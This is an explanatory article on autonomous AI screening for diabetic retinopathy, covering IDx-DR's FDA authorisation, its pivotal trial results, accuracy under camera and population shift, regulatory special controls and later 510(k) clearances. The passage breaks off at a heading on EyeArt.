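# Autonomous AI screening for diabetic retinopathy: regulatory clearance, accuracy at new clinics and on new cameras, and monitoring after clearance

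## What an autonomous screening system does and how its accuracy is measured

Autonomous AI screening for diabetic retinopathy uses software to read photographs of the retina and report whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist, with no clinician interpreting the images. Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that high blood sugar causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. About 30% of people with diabetes have DR, and it is a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. The review gives estimates of 589 million people with diabetes in 2024 and 233,000 ophthalmologists worldwide, most of them in high-income countries. Much of the interest in automated reading comes from this imbalance.

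### Why people without symptoms need screening

Diabetic retinopathy begins with microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the walls of the smallest vessels in the retina. Blood then leaks into the retina, and later the retina's blood supply falls short. The eye responds by growing new vessels, which are fragile and can easily bleed into the gel that fills the eye. Scar tissue can also pull the retina out of place. Clinicians call the disease non-proliferative before new vessels appear and proliferative once they do.

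Diabetic macular edema (DME) is swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina that gives sharp vision, caused by fluid leaking from damaged blood vessels. The leak can start at any stage of retinopathy, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), so a person with otherwise slight damage may still have swelling that threatens sight. The National Eye Institute's *Diabetic Retinopathy* estimates that about 1 in 15 people with diabetes develop DME over time.

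Diabetic retinopathy is a good candidate for screening because it is common, treatable and usually causes no symptoms early on. Some people notice nothing even when the disease is advanced. In a large trial of laser treatment for proliferative disease, which the American Diabetes Association cites, severe vision loss occurred in 15.9% of untreated eyes and 6.4% of treated ones. Doctors now also inject drugs that block the growth signal for new vessels, and these drugs improve vision for many people with macular edema.

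The association recommends a first dilated eye examination five years after onset for type 1 diabetes and at diagnosis for type 2, when high blood sugar may already have gone unnoticed for years. Examinations then follow every year, or every one to two years after normal results in people whose blood sugar is under control. NHS England runs a national screening programme for people with diabetes aged 12 and over. The United States has no such programme, and attendance is poor, though estimates depend heavily on the method of counting. The review in Retinal Physician reports that fewer than two-thirds of US adults with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) cites insurance-claims data in which only 15.3% of people with diabetes get a regular eye examination. Placing a camera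 in the clinic where people already go for their diabetes care is meant to get more of them examined.

### One visit, from camera to referral

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how staff in primary care offices used it.

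The operator is a member of the clinic's staff with four hours of training and no earlier experience of eye photography. The operator seats the patient at a tabletop camera that works through an undilated pupil and takes two 45-degree colour photographs of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the centre of the macula. A program on the clinic's computer then sends the four images over a secure internet connection to a server in a data centre, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces on its *IDx-DR* page.

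Before the system looks for disease, a quality algorithm checks whether the images cover the right area of retina and have adequate focus, colour balance and exposure. It returns a result within seconds. If the images fail, it reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator puts dilating drops in the patient's eyes, waits until both pupils are at least 5 mm wide or 30 minutes have passed, and makes up to three more attempts.

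Once the images pass, the diagnostic algorithm runs. IDx-DR has separate detectors for the characteristic lesions of DR, such as microaneurysms, haemorrhages and the fatty deposits known as exudates, and another algorithm combines their outputs. Other designs use a single neural network that computes a score directly from the whole photograph. Both designs report disease when the score is above a set value, called the operating threshold.

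The visit ends with one of three outputs:

- **Disease detected.** The clinic refers the patient to an eye care provider immediately.
- **Disease not detected.** The clinic urges the patient to come back for another test at an appropriate interval.
- **Ungradable**, which IDx-DR reports as insufficient quality. The clinic retests the patient at once or makes a referral.

An ungradable result needs follow-up because disease may be the cause. The FDA warns in its summary that a patient who still gets no result after dilation may have a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy. A negative result does not rule out glaucoma, which the software does not look for and for which people with diabetes are at higher risk. The American Diabetes Association says that photographs do not replace a full dilated examination.

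### Autonomous use and triage use

In the visit above, nobody looks at the photographs before the patient gets an answer. Many national programmes intend to use AI differently. England's programme screened 2.2 million people in 2017 to 2018, and up to three trained graders read each person's photographs. The AI screening that researchers have evaluated there replaces only the first grader. Human graders read every set of images that the software flags and a sample of those it clears (a random 10% in one evaluation). According to the review in Retinal Physician, Scotland adopted this kind of automated triage in 2011, and Singapore uses a semi-automated version of a system named SELENA+.

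Under triage, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a grader's time and the patient may never hear of it, whereas under autonomous use it sends the patient to an unnecessary specialist appointment. A missed case has much the same effect in both settings, because the patient goes home with a clear result unless the images happen to fall into the review sample. The FDA judged missed cases the main risk of IDx-DR, but was partly reassured because the disease progresses slowly, which gives later screening rounds a chance to catch them. Because false alarms do less harm under triage, a triage programme can tolerate many more of them in exchange for fewer misses, so accuracy figures from triage do not by themselves show that a system is fit to work alone.

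### What counts as disease

Researchers grade diabetic retinopathy on the scale of the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS). *Classification of diabetic retinopathy* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) traces its history. A grader scores 21 kinds of lesion in each of seven photographic fields per eye, and a computer program turns the scores into one of 14 levels, from 10 (no retinopathy) to 85 (advanced proliferative disease). The numbers are only labels, so a level twice as high is not twice as severe. The scale is trusted because its levels predicted progression to proliferative disease in a follow-up of 3,711 untreated eyes. It is far too laborious for a clinic, and in 2002 an international group condensed it into the five grades of the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) scale, which most clinicians now use.

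The two scales use the same words for different levels of disease. ETDRS level 35 is "mild" on the ETDRS research scale but "moderate" on the ICDR clinical scale. Abràmoff and colleagues avoid both words in their 2024 paper for this reason and give ETDRS numbers where they can. The American Diabetes Association recommends prompt referral for "moderate or worse" non-proliferative disease, so a clinic that read the phrase on the ETDRS scale would not refer patients at level 35, while a clinic using ICDR would.

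Three targets recur in studies of screening software:

- **More-than-mild DR (mtmDR)**, the target of the US clearances, is ETDRS level 35 or higher, or macular edema, in the worse eye.
- **Vision-threatening DR** is ETDRS level 53 or higher, or macular edema.
- **Referable DR** is disease that calls for referral, usually ICDR moderate or worse, or macular edema, but the definition varies by study.

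The threshold of level 35 follows the American Academy of Ophthalmology, which recommends yearly follow-up through level 20 and more frequent follow-up from level 35. Abràmoff and colleagues put the three-year risk of proliferative disease without treatment at 18.5% for eyes at level 35 or above, compared with at most 1.8% for eyes at level 20 or below.

Macular edema is defined separately, and the definition depends on how the retina is imaged. The ETDRS investigators used stereoscopic photographs, which give graders a sense of depth. They counted edema as clinically significant if the retina was thickened within 500 micrometres of the centre of the macula, if exudates lay within that distance next to thickened retina, or if a larger thickened zone came close to the centre. Graders can also find edema with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the retina in cross-section.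 The IDx-DR trial set its OCT threshold at an average thickness above 300 micrometres in the central millimetre. The two methods do not identify the same people. Some studies leave edema out. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026), a study from Lodi in Italy, defines referable disease as moderate DR or worse and excludes macular disease because two flat photographs per eye cannot reliably show it.

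National programmes set different thresholds for referral. The table compares the scales with the English definitions, which the NHS updated in December 2025, and the Scottish scheme in *Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, 2025). For the severe grades, it also uses *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (Cleland, 2023). The matches are approximate, since the programmes count features on fewer photographs than ETDRS graders do, and both countries grade the macula separately.

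| ETDRS level | Name on the ETDRS scale | ICDR grade | mtmDR? | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No retinopathy | None | No | R0, routine screening | R0, routine screening |
| 20 | Very mild | Mild | No | R1, yearly screening | R1, yearly screening |
| 35 | Mild | Moderate | Yes | R1, yearly screening | R1, yearly screening |
| 43 | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | R2, extra surveillance or hospital | R2, rescreen at 6 months |
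| 47 | Moderately severe | Moderate | Yes | R2, extra surveillance or hospital | R3, referral |
| 53 | Severe | Severe | Yes | R2 (higher risk), hospital | R3, referral |
| 60 and above | Proliferative | Proliferative | Yes | R3, hospital if active | R4, urgent referral if active |

A person at level 35 without macular edema counts as a positive case in a US trial, but in Edinburgh or London would be called back for routine yearly screening.

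### The reference standard

Researchers measure the software's accuracy by comparing its results with a separate grading that they treat as the truth, called the reference standard. The quality of this standard affects the measured accuracy as much as the software does. Abràmoff and colleagues rank reference standards in levels. For Level I, certified photographers dilate the pupils and take widefield stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans, and several readers at a specialised reading centre grade them on scales with a known link to later vision loss. For Level II, reading-centre graders produce gradings without a known link to vision loss, for example from the same simple photographs that the software receives. Level III is the judgement of several clinical experts outside a formal reading centre. Much published work uses a weaker standard than any of these. In the Lodi study, for example,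 one experienced ophthalmologist graded the same images as the software.

Suppose a full Level I examination finds disease in 100 people, but in 20 of them the signs lie outside the area the clinic's camera covers or are swelling that a flat photograph cannot show. The software flags 76 of the other 80 people and none of these 20, so its sensitivity against the full examination is 76%. Graders who see only the clinic's photographs would count just 80 people as diseased, and against their grading the same software's sensitivity is 95%. Abràmoff and colleagues scored one system both ways on the same set of images from a handheld camera. Its sensitivity was far higher against the Level II standard, although, as they wrote, "its true performance did not change".

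The system's maker funded that study and benefits from a ranking that puts its own kind of trial at the top. The optical argument still holds, because no reader can grade retina that is missing from the photograph. But the right standard depends on the purpose and is not always the strictest. A programme deciding whether software can replace its first grader should compare the two on the photographs that the grader sees. A clinic that wants to know how many of its patients have disease that screening would miss needs the wider examination.

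### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. Both depend on the operating threshold, the score above which the software flags a person. Lowering it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and researchers often summarise performance by the area under this curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A clinic, however, uses a single threshold, which the manufacturer has fixed. If a new camera shifts all the scores downwards, sensitivity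 at that threshold can be poor even when the AUC is high.

Patients and doctors ask a different question, namely what a particular result means. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared people who do not. These depend on prevalence, the share of people screened who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

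In a hypothetical example, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 people at each of two clinics. At one clinic, 24% of people have the disease, close to the share in the IDx-DR trial, and at the other, 10% do.

| Per 1,000 people screened | Prevalence 24% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 216 | 90 |
| Diseased and missed | 24 | 10 |
| Healthy and cleared | 684 | 810 |
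| Healthy and flagged | 76 | 90 |
| PPV | 74% | 50% |
| NPV | 97% | 99% |

At the second clinic, half of the referrals are false alarms, even though the software is as accurate as it was at the first. The NPV is higher there mostly because a smaller share of patients have the disease. Prevalence can also change at a single clinic over time, because early rounds of screening find the backlog of undiagnosed disease and later rounds find fewer cases.

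Three details of counting can move the headline figures.

Sensitivity and specificity usually cover only people who received a result, so ungradable cases need to be considered first. Trials report the share of people who received a result as "imageability". A careful analysis also calculates a worst case, counting every ungradable patient as an error.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether results are counted per eye or per person. A person is positive if either eye is, so a healthy person has two chances of a false alarm. If each healthy eye had a 95% chance of being correctly cleared, and errors in the two eyes were independent, only about 90% of healthy people would be cleared. In practice, errors in a person's two eyes are related, so the FDA does not let manufacturers assume independence without justification.

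Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of severity in the sample, because advanced disease is easier to detect than disease just above the diagnostic threshold. Abràmoff and colleagues object to trials that add patients already under care for DR. Clinicians have already diagnosed these patients, so adding them skews the sample towards disease that is easy to recognise.

### The same software in a new place

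An evaluation "without retraining" leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned from its training images) and its operating threshold as the manufacturer released them. Researchers who choose a new threshold after looking at local results have tested a different product from the one on sale, even if they leave the weights unchanged. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside company locked the software before enrolment began and denied the manufacturer access to it until the data were final.

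The test patients must also be new to the model. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on DR software, found that some early studies divided their data by image instead of by patient. One of a patient's eyes could then be in the training set and the other in the test set, which inflated the results.

Dataset shift is any difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data the model processes in use. There are three kinds, and each requires a different remedy.

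**Shift in the images** comes from differences in the camera's sensor, optics, resolution and field of view, in whether staff dilate the pupil, and in how well they take the photograph. These differences change the pixels even when the retina is the same, and can raise or lower the software's scores. Sensitivity, specificity and the number of ungradable images may change as a result.

**Shift in patients and prevalence** covers changes in age, ethnicity, other eye conditions such as cataract, and how common and severe the disease is. A change in prevalence alone alters the predictive values, as in the two clinics above, but not sensitivity or specificity. A change in the kind of patient can alter all four measures. For instance, older patients with cloudy lenses give poorer photographs, so a shift in patients often brings a shift in images.

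A **shift in grading rules** changes the reference standard used to judge the software, while the photographs, patients and outputs stay the same. A system that detected mtmDR perfectly would flag every patient at ETDRS level 35, but an English programme would count those without referable macular disease as false positives. The rules also change within a country. The NHS no longer refers people for venous loops, a distortion of the retinal veins, and it now sends people with lower-risk R2 disease to surveillance imaging before any hospital visit. Scotland revised its own scheme in 2025. If measured accuracy drops because of such a revision, retraining on local photographs would be the wrong response. Scoring the same stored outputs under both the old and the new rules isolates the effect of the revision, because only the rules differ between the two scores.

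## How the first system was authorised in the United States

On 11 April 2018, the FDA allowed IDx, a company in Coralville, Iowa, to market IDx-DR for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the system as LumineticsCore, according to Digital Diagnostics' *FDA to expedite review of LumineticsCore® (formerly known as IDx-DR)* (2018). The clinical evidence came from one trial in primary care and a small repeatability study.

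### Why IDx used the De Novo route

US law sorts medical devices into three classes according to the controls they need. Class I devices need only the general controls that apply to all devices. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, which usually takes longer. A new type of device starts in class III automatically, according to the FDA's order on skin-cancer software, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026).

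The usual way to avoid premarket approval is 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the US market, called the predicate. IDx had no predicate, because the FDA had not yet authorised any software that screened for retinopathy without a clinician. De Novo authorisation is for devices without a predicate. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency grants a request if general and special controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. If the agency declines, the device stays in class III and the company may not sell it.

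A successful request also creates a new type of device with its own regulation, and later manufacturers can use the authorised product as their predicate. The evidence that the FDA accepted from the company therefore became a reference point for IDx's competitors.

The FDA decided on IDx's De Novo request 89 days after the company submitted it on 12 January 2018. The agency's stated goal for such requests is 150 review days. The FDA had designated IDx-DR a Breakthrough Device, a status for products that promise more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition (FDA, 2018). The status brings faster review and intensive guidance during development. FDA staff also advised on the trial's endpoints, statistical tests and design.

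### How the trial worked

IDx paid for the trial, and its lead author, Michael Abràmoff, was the company's founder and president, according to the University of Iowa Research Park (2018). Several arrangements limited the company's influence. A contract research organisation managed the data and audited the sites, and the photographers, graders and statisticians worked without knowing the software's results. The software was also locked (see the previous section).

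Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people between January and July 2017. Participants were at least 22 years old and had diabetes but no visual symptoms. Abràmoff and colleagues excluded anyone with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, and anyone who had already had retinal laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery.

The camera operators were staff at the practices who confirmed in writing that they had never photographed eyes. They received four hours of initial training and none after that. Each trainee also documented successful imaging of 10 people before the trial, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces.

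An ordinary sample of primary care patients might have contained too few people with disease to measure sensitivity well. Partway through, the investigators therefore began to seek out people at higher risk, mainly those whose HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was above 9.0%. This enrichment supplied 319 of the 819 people in the main analysis. More-than-mild DR (mtmDR) was present in 101 of those 319 (32%) and in 97 of the other 500 (19%). The 19% figure is the better guide to prevalence in an ordinary clinic, although the paper describes the overall prevalence, about 24%, as that of a representative sample.

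After the operator obtained an IDx-DR result, a certified ophthalmic photographer dilated the patient's pupils, if they were not already dilated, and took the reference images with a different camera. These were four pairs of widefield stereoscopic photographs per eye, covering more than twice the area of retina that IDx-DR analyses, and an OCT scan of the macula. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs on the ETDRS scale, and the majority grade was used. The main analysis counted macular edema only if it was visible in the photographs. A secondary analysis also counted edema that appeared only on OCT.

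The FDA's summary gives performance thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the formal statistical test was easier to pass. According to the trial paper, success meant ruling out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The investigators assumed the higher figures, their "alternative hypotheses", when they calculated how many people to enrol.

### What the trial found

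| Measure | Count | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for mtmDR | 173 of 198 | 87.4% | 81.9% to 92.9% |
| Specificity for mtmDR | 556 of 621 | 89.5% | 86.9% to 93.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 173 of 238 | 72.7% | not given |
| Negative predictive value | 556 of 581 | 95.7% | not given |
| Sensitivity for vision-threatening DR | 37 of 38 | 97.4% | 86.2% to 99.9% |
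| Sensitivity for edema visible in photographs | 28 of 29 | 96.6% | 82.2% to 99.9% |
| Sensitivity for central edema on OCT | 16 of 19 | 84.2% | 60.4% to 96.6% |

The trial paper's headline figures, 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, are slightly different and come from a regression model. The model's specificity estimate corrects for the trial's enrichment with people whose diabetes was poorly controlled, since they may be more likely to get a false positive for mtmDR.

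Both results passed the formal test, but the evidence is stronger for specificity, whose whole confidence interval lies above the 82.5% threshold. Although the sensitivity estimate is above its 85% threshold, the interval extends down to 81.9%, so the true sensitivity could be a few points below the threshold.

The software missed 25 people. It flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 people with proliferative disease, and missed only one person with edema visible in the photographs. At least 24 of the 25 were therefore at level 35, the mild end of the target range, without such edema. The English and Scottish programmes would call most people like this back for routine yearly screening. Because only 16 people had proliferative disease, the result is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about one in five for that group.

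Using only the stereoscopic photographs, the reading centre's experts recognised central macular edema in 6 of the 19 people who had it on OCT. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19 from flat photographs. Because the software reports a single result for the whole patient, other signs of retinopathy may have triggered many of those 16 positives, so the comparison does not show that it detects swelling better than the experts. When the investigators added edema found only on OCT to the definition of disease, estimated sensitivity fell slightly, to 85.9%.

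An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in an earlier laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop of about 10 points in the trial and suggest three causes. In the laboratory study, graders had seen only the same flat photographs as the software. In the trial, experienced photographers rather than novices took the reference images, and patients were enrolled as they came instead of images being selected. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the retina directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of disease by the ETDRS standard. Those studies involved other patients, so their results are not directly comparable with the trial's.

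Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, race, ethnicity, HbA1c, cloudiness of the lens or trial site. Specificity was higher in people over 65, perhaps because younger retinas have a shiny surface layer that the software can mistake for exudates. These comparisons could have overlooked real differences, since the software missed only 25 cases across all the groups. Only 12 of the people analysed were Asian.

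The positive predictive value would be lower without enrichment. At 19% prevalence and the same sensitivity and specificity, about 67% of positive results would be correct.

### The people missing from the main result

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed all the procedures. The accuracy figures cover 819 of them, because the other 73 lacked either a reference grading or a result from the software.

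The FDA's summary divides these 73 people in two inconsistent ways. In one passage, 40 people had no usable reference grading and 33 had no software result, while in another the numbers are 35 and 38. The trial paper uses 40 and 33 throughout, which gives the reported imageability of 96.1% (819 of 852). With 35 and 38 it would be 95.6%, so the discrepancy has little practical effect.

The investigators also calculated a worst case, in which sensitivity falls to 80.7% and specificity is 89.8%. In the FDA's summary, this calculation assumes that all 35 people without a reference grading had mtmDR, whereas in the trial paper it assumes that the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded people, whichever result it had given. The paper's version fits the numbers better. If every ungraded person had the disease, specificity would stay the same, because it is calculated only from people without the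 disease, but 89.8% matches neither the observed specificity nor the corrected one.

On either description, the worst case covers people whom the reading centre could not grade. It does not cover the 33 whose photographs the software could not read, 10 of whom had mtmDR. How to count those 10 depends on what the clinic does next:

- If the clinic refers everyone with an ungradable result, as the label instructs, all 10 reach a specialist. Sensitivity is then 183 of 208, or 88.0%. The cost is 23 more unnecessary referrals, which lower specificity to 86.3%.
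- If the clinic sends these people home and nobody follows up, all 10 count as missed. Sensitivity is then 173 of 208, or 83.2%, and adding the investigators' worst case brings it to about 77%.

The 73 excluded people also differed from those analysed. Almost half (48%) had a cloudy lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those analysed. Cataract makes the retina hard to photograph, even for experts. Abràmoff and colleagues report no other significant differences, based on mean age and the overall distribution of race. But 48% of the excluded group were 65 or older, compared with 31% of those analysed, and 47% were Black, compared with 28%. Simple comparisons of these shares suggest that neither gap is likely to be due to chance. A clinic with many older patients can expect more ungradable results than the trial's 4%, and has less evidence about how accurate the software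 will be for those patients.

Getting a usable photograph often took more than one attempt. Among people who received a result, 64.7% needed only one set of four photographs, and 23.6% needed dilating drops. Most of those given drops got a result on the first attempt after dilation (19.7% of everyone with a result), and the other 3.9% needed more attempts. A clinic that plans for quick visits without drops will therefore need another arrangement for about a quarter of its patients.

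### What the precision study tested

A separate study examined whether IDx-DR produces the same result when different operators photograph the same patient. The study included 24 people from the trial, 12 with mtmDR and 12 without. Three operators using two Topcon NW400 cameras photographed each person 10 times in total, producing 240 sets of images. The software rejected five sets, all from one person. For 23 of the 24 people, each person's results were all the same. The other person had nine negative results and one positive. The FDA reports this as 99.6% agreement, or 234 of 235 results.

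That percentage makes the evidence look more extensive than it is, because 10 results from one person are not 10 independent tests. One of the 24 people had an inconsistent result, and with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. The percentage also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so software that gave a patient the same wrong answer 10 times would score 100%.

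The study also provides no evidence about other camera models. All NW400s have the same sensor, lens and image processing design, so comparing two of them shows only differences between units and between operators. Another model could shift the software's scores even if every operator followed the instructions.

### The special controls

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new device type, the "retinal diagnostic software device", and set six special controls that apply to IDx-DR and to later devices of that type. The agency added these controls to the Code of Federal Regulations in January 2022 as 21 CFR 886.1100, and the text in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* was current in August 2026.

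The table matches each control to the risks that the FDA identified in its decision summary.

| Special control | What the manufacturer must provide | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software verification and validation | A full technical description, including the algorithms; the expected effect of camera characteristics, with minimum specifications; a process for managing security weaknesses; safeguards against component failures and operator errors | False positives and false negatives from algorithm or software failure |
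| 2. Clinical performance data | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, under the expected conditions of use; the variation due to users and cameras | False positives and false negatives |
| 3. Training programme | Instructions for taking and processing good images | Operators submitting unsuitable images |
| 4. Human factors testing | Evidence of how the training affects users' performance | Operators submitting unsuitable images |
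| 5. Change protocol | A definition of how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | False positives and false negatives after a change |
| 6. Labelling | Instructions, warnings and a summary of the clinical results and the people tested | False negatives that delay care; operators submitting unsuitable images |

Three of the controls deal with hardware. The first requires the manufacturer to describe how the camera affects performance. For IDx-DR, the minimum specification was two images per eye of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The second requires clinical data on variation between cameras, which IDx provided using two NW400 cameras. The sixth requires warnings about anything in the photography that could reduce image quality.

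The second, third, fourth and sixth controls involve users. IDx tested its operator training in several stages, ending with the pivotal trial. The target was a modest one, that novice operators capture four good images in at least 80% of the people they photographed, and they did so in 96%.

Under the fifth control, which covers later changes, IDx gave the FDA a protocol that defines which software changes would require a new 510(k) submission before sale. The version of IDx-DR in the trial had fixed software and a fixed operating threshold, so it did not keep learning from the patients it screened, although the regulation's description of this type of device as containing an "adaptive algorithm" could suggest that it did. The protocol applies only when the manufacturer changes the device, so it does not cover changes at a clinic, such as older patients or worse photographs.

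None of the six controls requires the manufacturer to measure accuracy after the device goes on sale, though general reporting duties apply separately. The FDA could have required more, because the statute, as published by GovInfo, lists "postmarket surveillance" and "patient registries" among the possible special controls.

The agency has since used that power for another kind of diagnostic device. In its 2026 order on software that helps doctors assess suspicious skin lesions, the FDA requires data from post-market surveillance unless it decides that the evidence gathered before sale is sufficient. It did so because the accuracy of doctors using the device may change over time and may differ from the results of retrospective studies. IDx's trial partly addresses the second concern, because it was prospective and took place in the kind of clinic where the device would be used, but it cannot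 show whether accuracy changes over time. The contrast with IDx-DR is striking because the skin devices only advise a doctor trained in skin cancer, while IDx-DR gives its result with no clinician checking the images.

### Why the label names one camera

The label restricts IDx-DR to the Topcon NW400, although many other cameras can meet the technical specification of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The restriction exists because every photograph that IDx-DR analysed in the pivotal trial and the precision study came from an NW400. The training and the rules for retaking photographs were also built around that camera, and the FDA's summary treats the camera, software, imaging protocol and training as one system.

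A clinic that connects a different camera therefore cannot assume from this authorisation that the sensitivity will be 87%. The manufacturer ran a new prospective study at eight primary care sites in 2023 to pair a later version of the system with a handheld camera, as Abràmoff and colleagues describe.

The authorisation also limits which patients a clinic may screen. IDx submitted no data on children. The FDA said clinics should not use IDx-DR during pregnancy, when retinopathy can progress very rapidly, or for people with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters. The intended use also excludes people already diagnosed with retinopathy.

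The trial data give some support to the warning that IDx-DR does not look for other eye diseases. The reading centre noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. IDx-DR gave a positive result for five of them and a negative result for six. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had some form of glaucoma.

### Was the FDA's judgement of benefits and risks sound?

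The FDA concluded that the benefits of IDx-DR outweighed its risks. The main benefit was that more people with diabetes would get screened and could receive treatment before losing sight. The agency considered false positives a minor problem, because everyone with diabetes should have a yearly eye examination anyway. That is reasonable for the individual patient, who loses some time but would see a specialist before any treatment. In a clinic or region with few specialists, however, unnecessary referrals would take up appointments that other patients need. In the trial, 65 of 238 referrals were unnecessary.

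The FDA relied on two safeguards against false negatives. Diabetic retinopathy progresses slowly, so repeat screening could catch cases missed earlier. Patients would also continue to see an eye care professional as usual, and those visits would reveal some of the missed cases.

How well repeat screening works depends on why the software missed the disease. If each miss were pure chance, the software would miss 12.6% of people with mtmDR in one round but only 1.6% in two rounds running. In the precision study, however, the software nearly always gave the same person the same answer, which suggests that chance plays a small part. Someone whose retina has not changed in a year will therefore probably get the same false negative again. The second screening helps mainly if the disease has progressed far enough for the software to detect it. In the trial, the software found every case at level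 43 or above, which is some reassurance, but the patient must still come back before the damage threatens sight.

The trial could not show whether patients come back, because each participant was screened only once. Low attendance at eye examinations gives reason to doubt that they do. When it announced the decision, the FDA said that about 50% of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. Abràmoff and colleagues report that adherence had not improved in 15 years, despite large efforts to raise it. Poor attendance is the best argument for putting a camera in primary care, but it also weakens both safeguards. Patients may find it easier to return to a familiar clinic than to visit a specialist, though neither the trial nor the FDA's summary contains data on this.

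The second safeguard has a further weakness. The decision summary assumes that some patients with false negatives will have an annual eye examination. The FDA's public announcement set a lower expectation, that patients would still need a complete examination at age 40, at 60 and whenever they had symptoms. A 45-year-old with a false negative and no symptoms could follow that advice and not see a specialist for 15 years, relying entirely on the software's yearly result.

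The FDA's case is strongest for people who would otherwise have no eye examination. For them, a test that detects 87% of cases is a large improvement, even if some never return. The case is weaker for people who already see a specialist every year and might stop because of a negative result from their primary care clinic.

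## How later systems, cameras and software versions were cleared

After the FDA authorised IDx-DR, competitors could use it as a predicate for their own systems. Between August 2020 and July 2026, the FDA granted seven 510(k) clearances for retinopathy screening software, three for new systems and four for changes to systems already on sale. The evidence ranged from trials with hundreds of new patients to no new clinical data, so buyers need to know which clearance covers the version and camera they are being offered.

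### What substantial equivalence means

A manufacturer must show that its device has the same intended use as the predicate. The technology may differ if the differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness and the data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Retinal software must also meet the six special controls, so a company with a new system has to supply clinical accuracy data.

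The regulation sets no minimum accuracy, and performance goals differ between trials. IDx had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, while AEYE Health, a later entrant, set out to rule out one below 82%. A company also doesn't have to test its software and the predicate on the same patients. In a summary published by the FDA (2026), iHealthScreen compares its product, iPredict-DR, with IDx-DR feature by feature. The two systems work with different cameras, and the company's explanation includes the statement that "Both cameras produce retinal images." The company also cites its own trial, which is the real evidence. The two products are legally equivalent but not interchangeable, and the current label does not allow a clinic to use iPredict-DR with IDx-DR's camera.

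The manufacturer writes the 510(k) summary and the FDA publishes it, so the arguments in it are the company's own, even though the agency has cleared the device. FDA staff wrote the longer decision summary for IDx-DR, which discusses the device's benefits and risks.

### Seven clearances and four manufacturers

| Clearance | Cameras | Images per eye | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt v2.1.0, August 2020 | Canon CR-2 AF and CR-2 Plus AF | 2 | New trial, 915 people |
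| IDx-DR update, June 2021 | Topcon NW400 | 2 | No new clinical data; software and usability tests |
| IDx-DR v2.3, June 2022 | Topcon NW400 | 2 | Re-run on stored images from 850 people in the 2017 trial |
| AEYE-DS, November 2022 | Topcon NW400 | 1 or 2 | New trial, 462 people analysed |
| EyeArt v2.2.0, June 2023 | Both Canons, plus Topcon NW400 | 2 | New study, 171 people analysed; re-run on stored images from 655 |
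| AEYE-DS, April 2024 | Topcon NW400, plus handheld Optomed Aurora | 1 or 2 (Topcon), 1 (Aurora) | Two studies with the Aurora, 317 and 362 people |
| iPredict-DR, July 2026 | iCare DRSplus | 2 | New trial, 871 people analysed |

The May 2026 review in Retinal Physician counts three cleared systems, which was correct until iPredict-DR became the fourth on 2 July. On 30 November, *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026) reported a newer clearance, for Mediwhale's Dr Noon CVD. This system estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from retinal photographs, and a clinic cannot use its clearance to screen for retinopathy.

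### EyeArt: results for each eye

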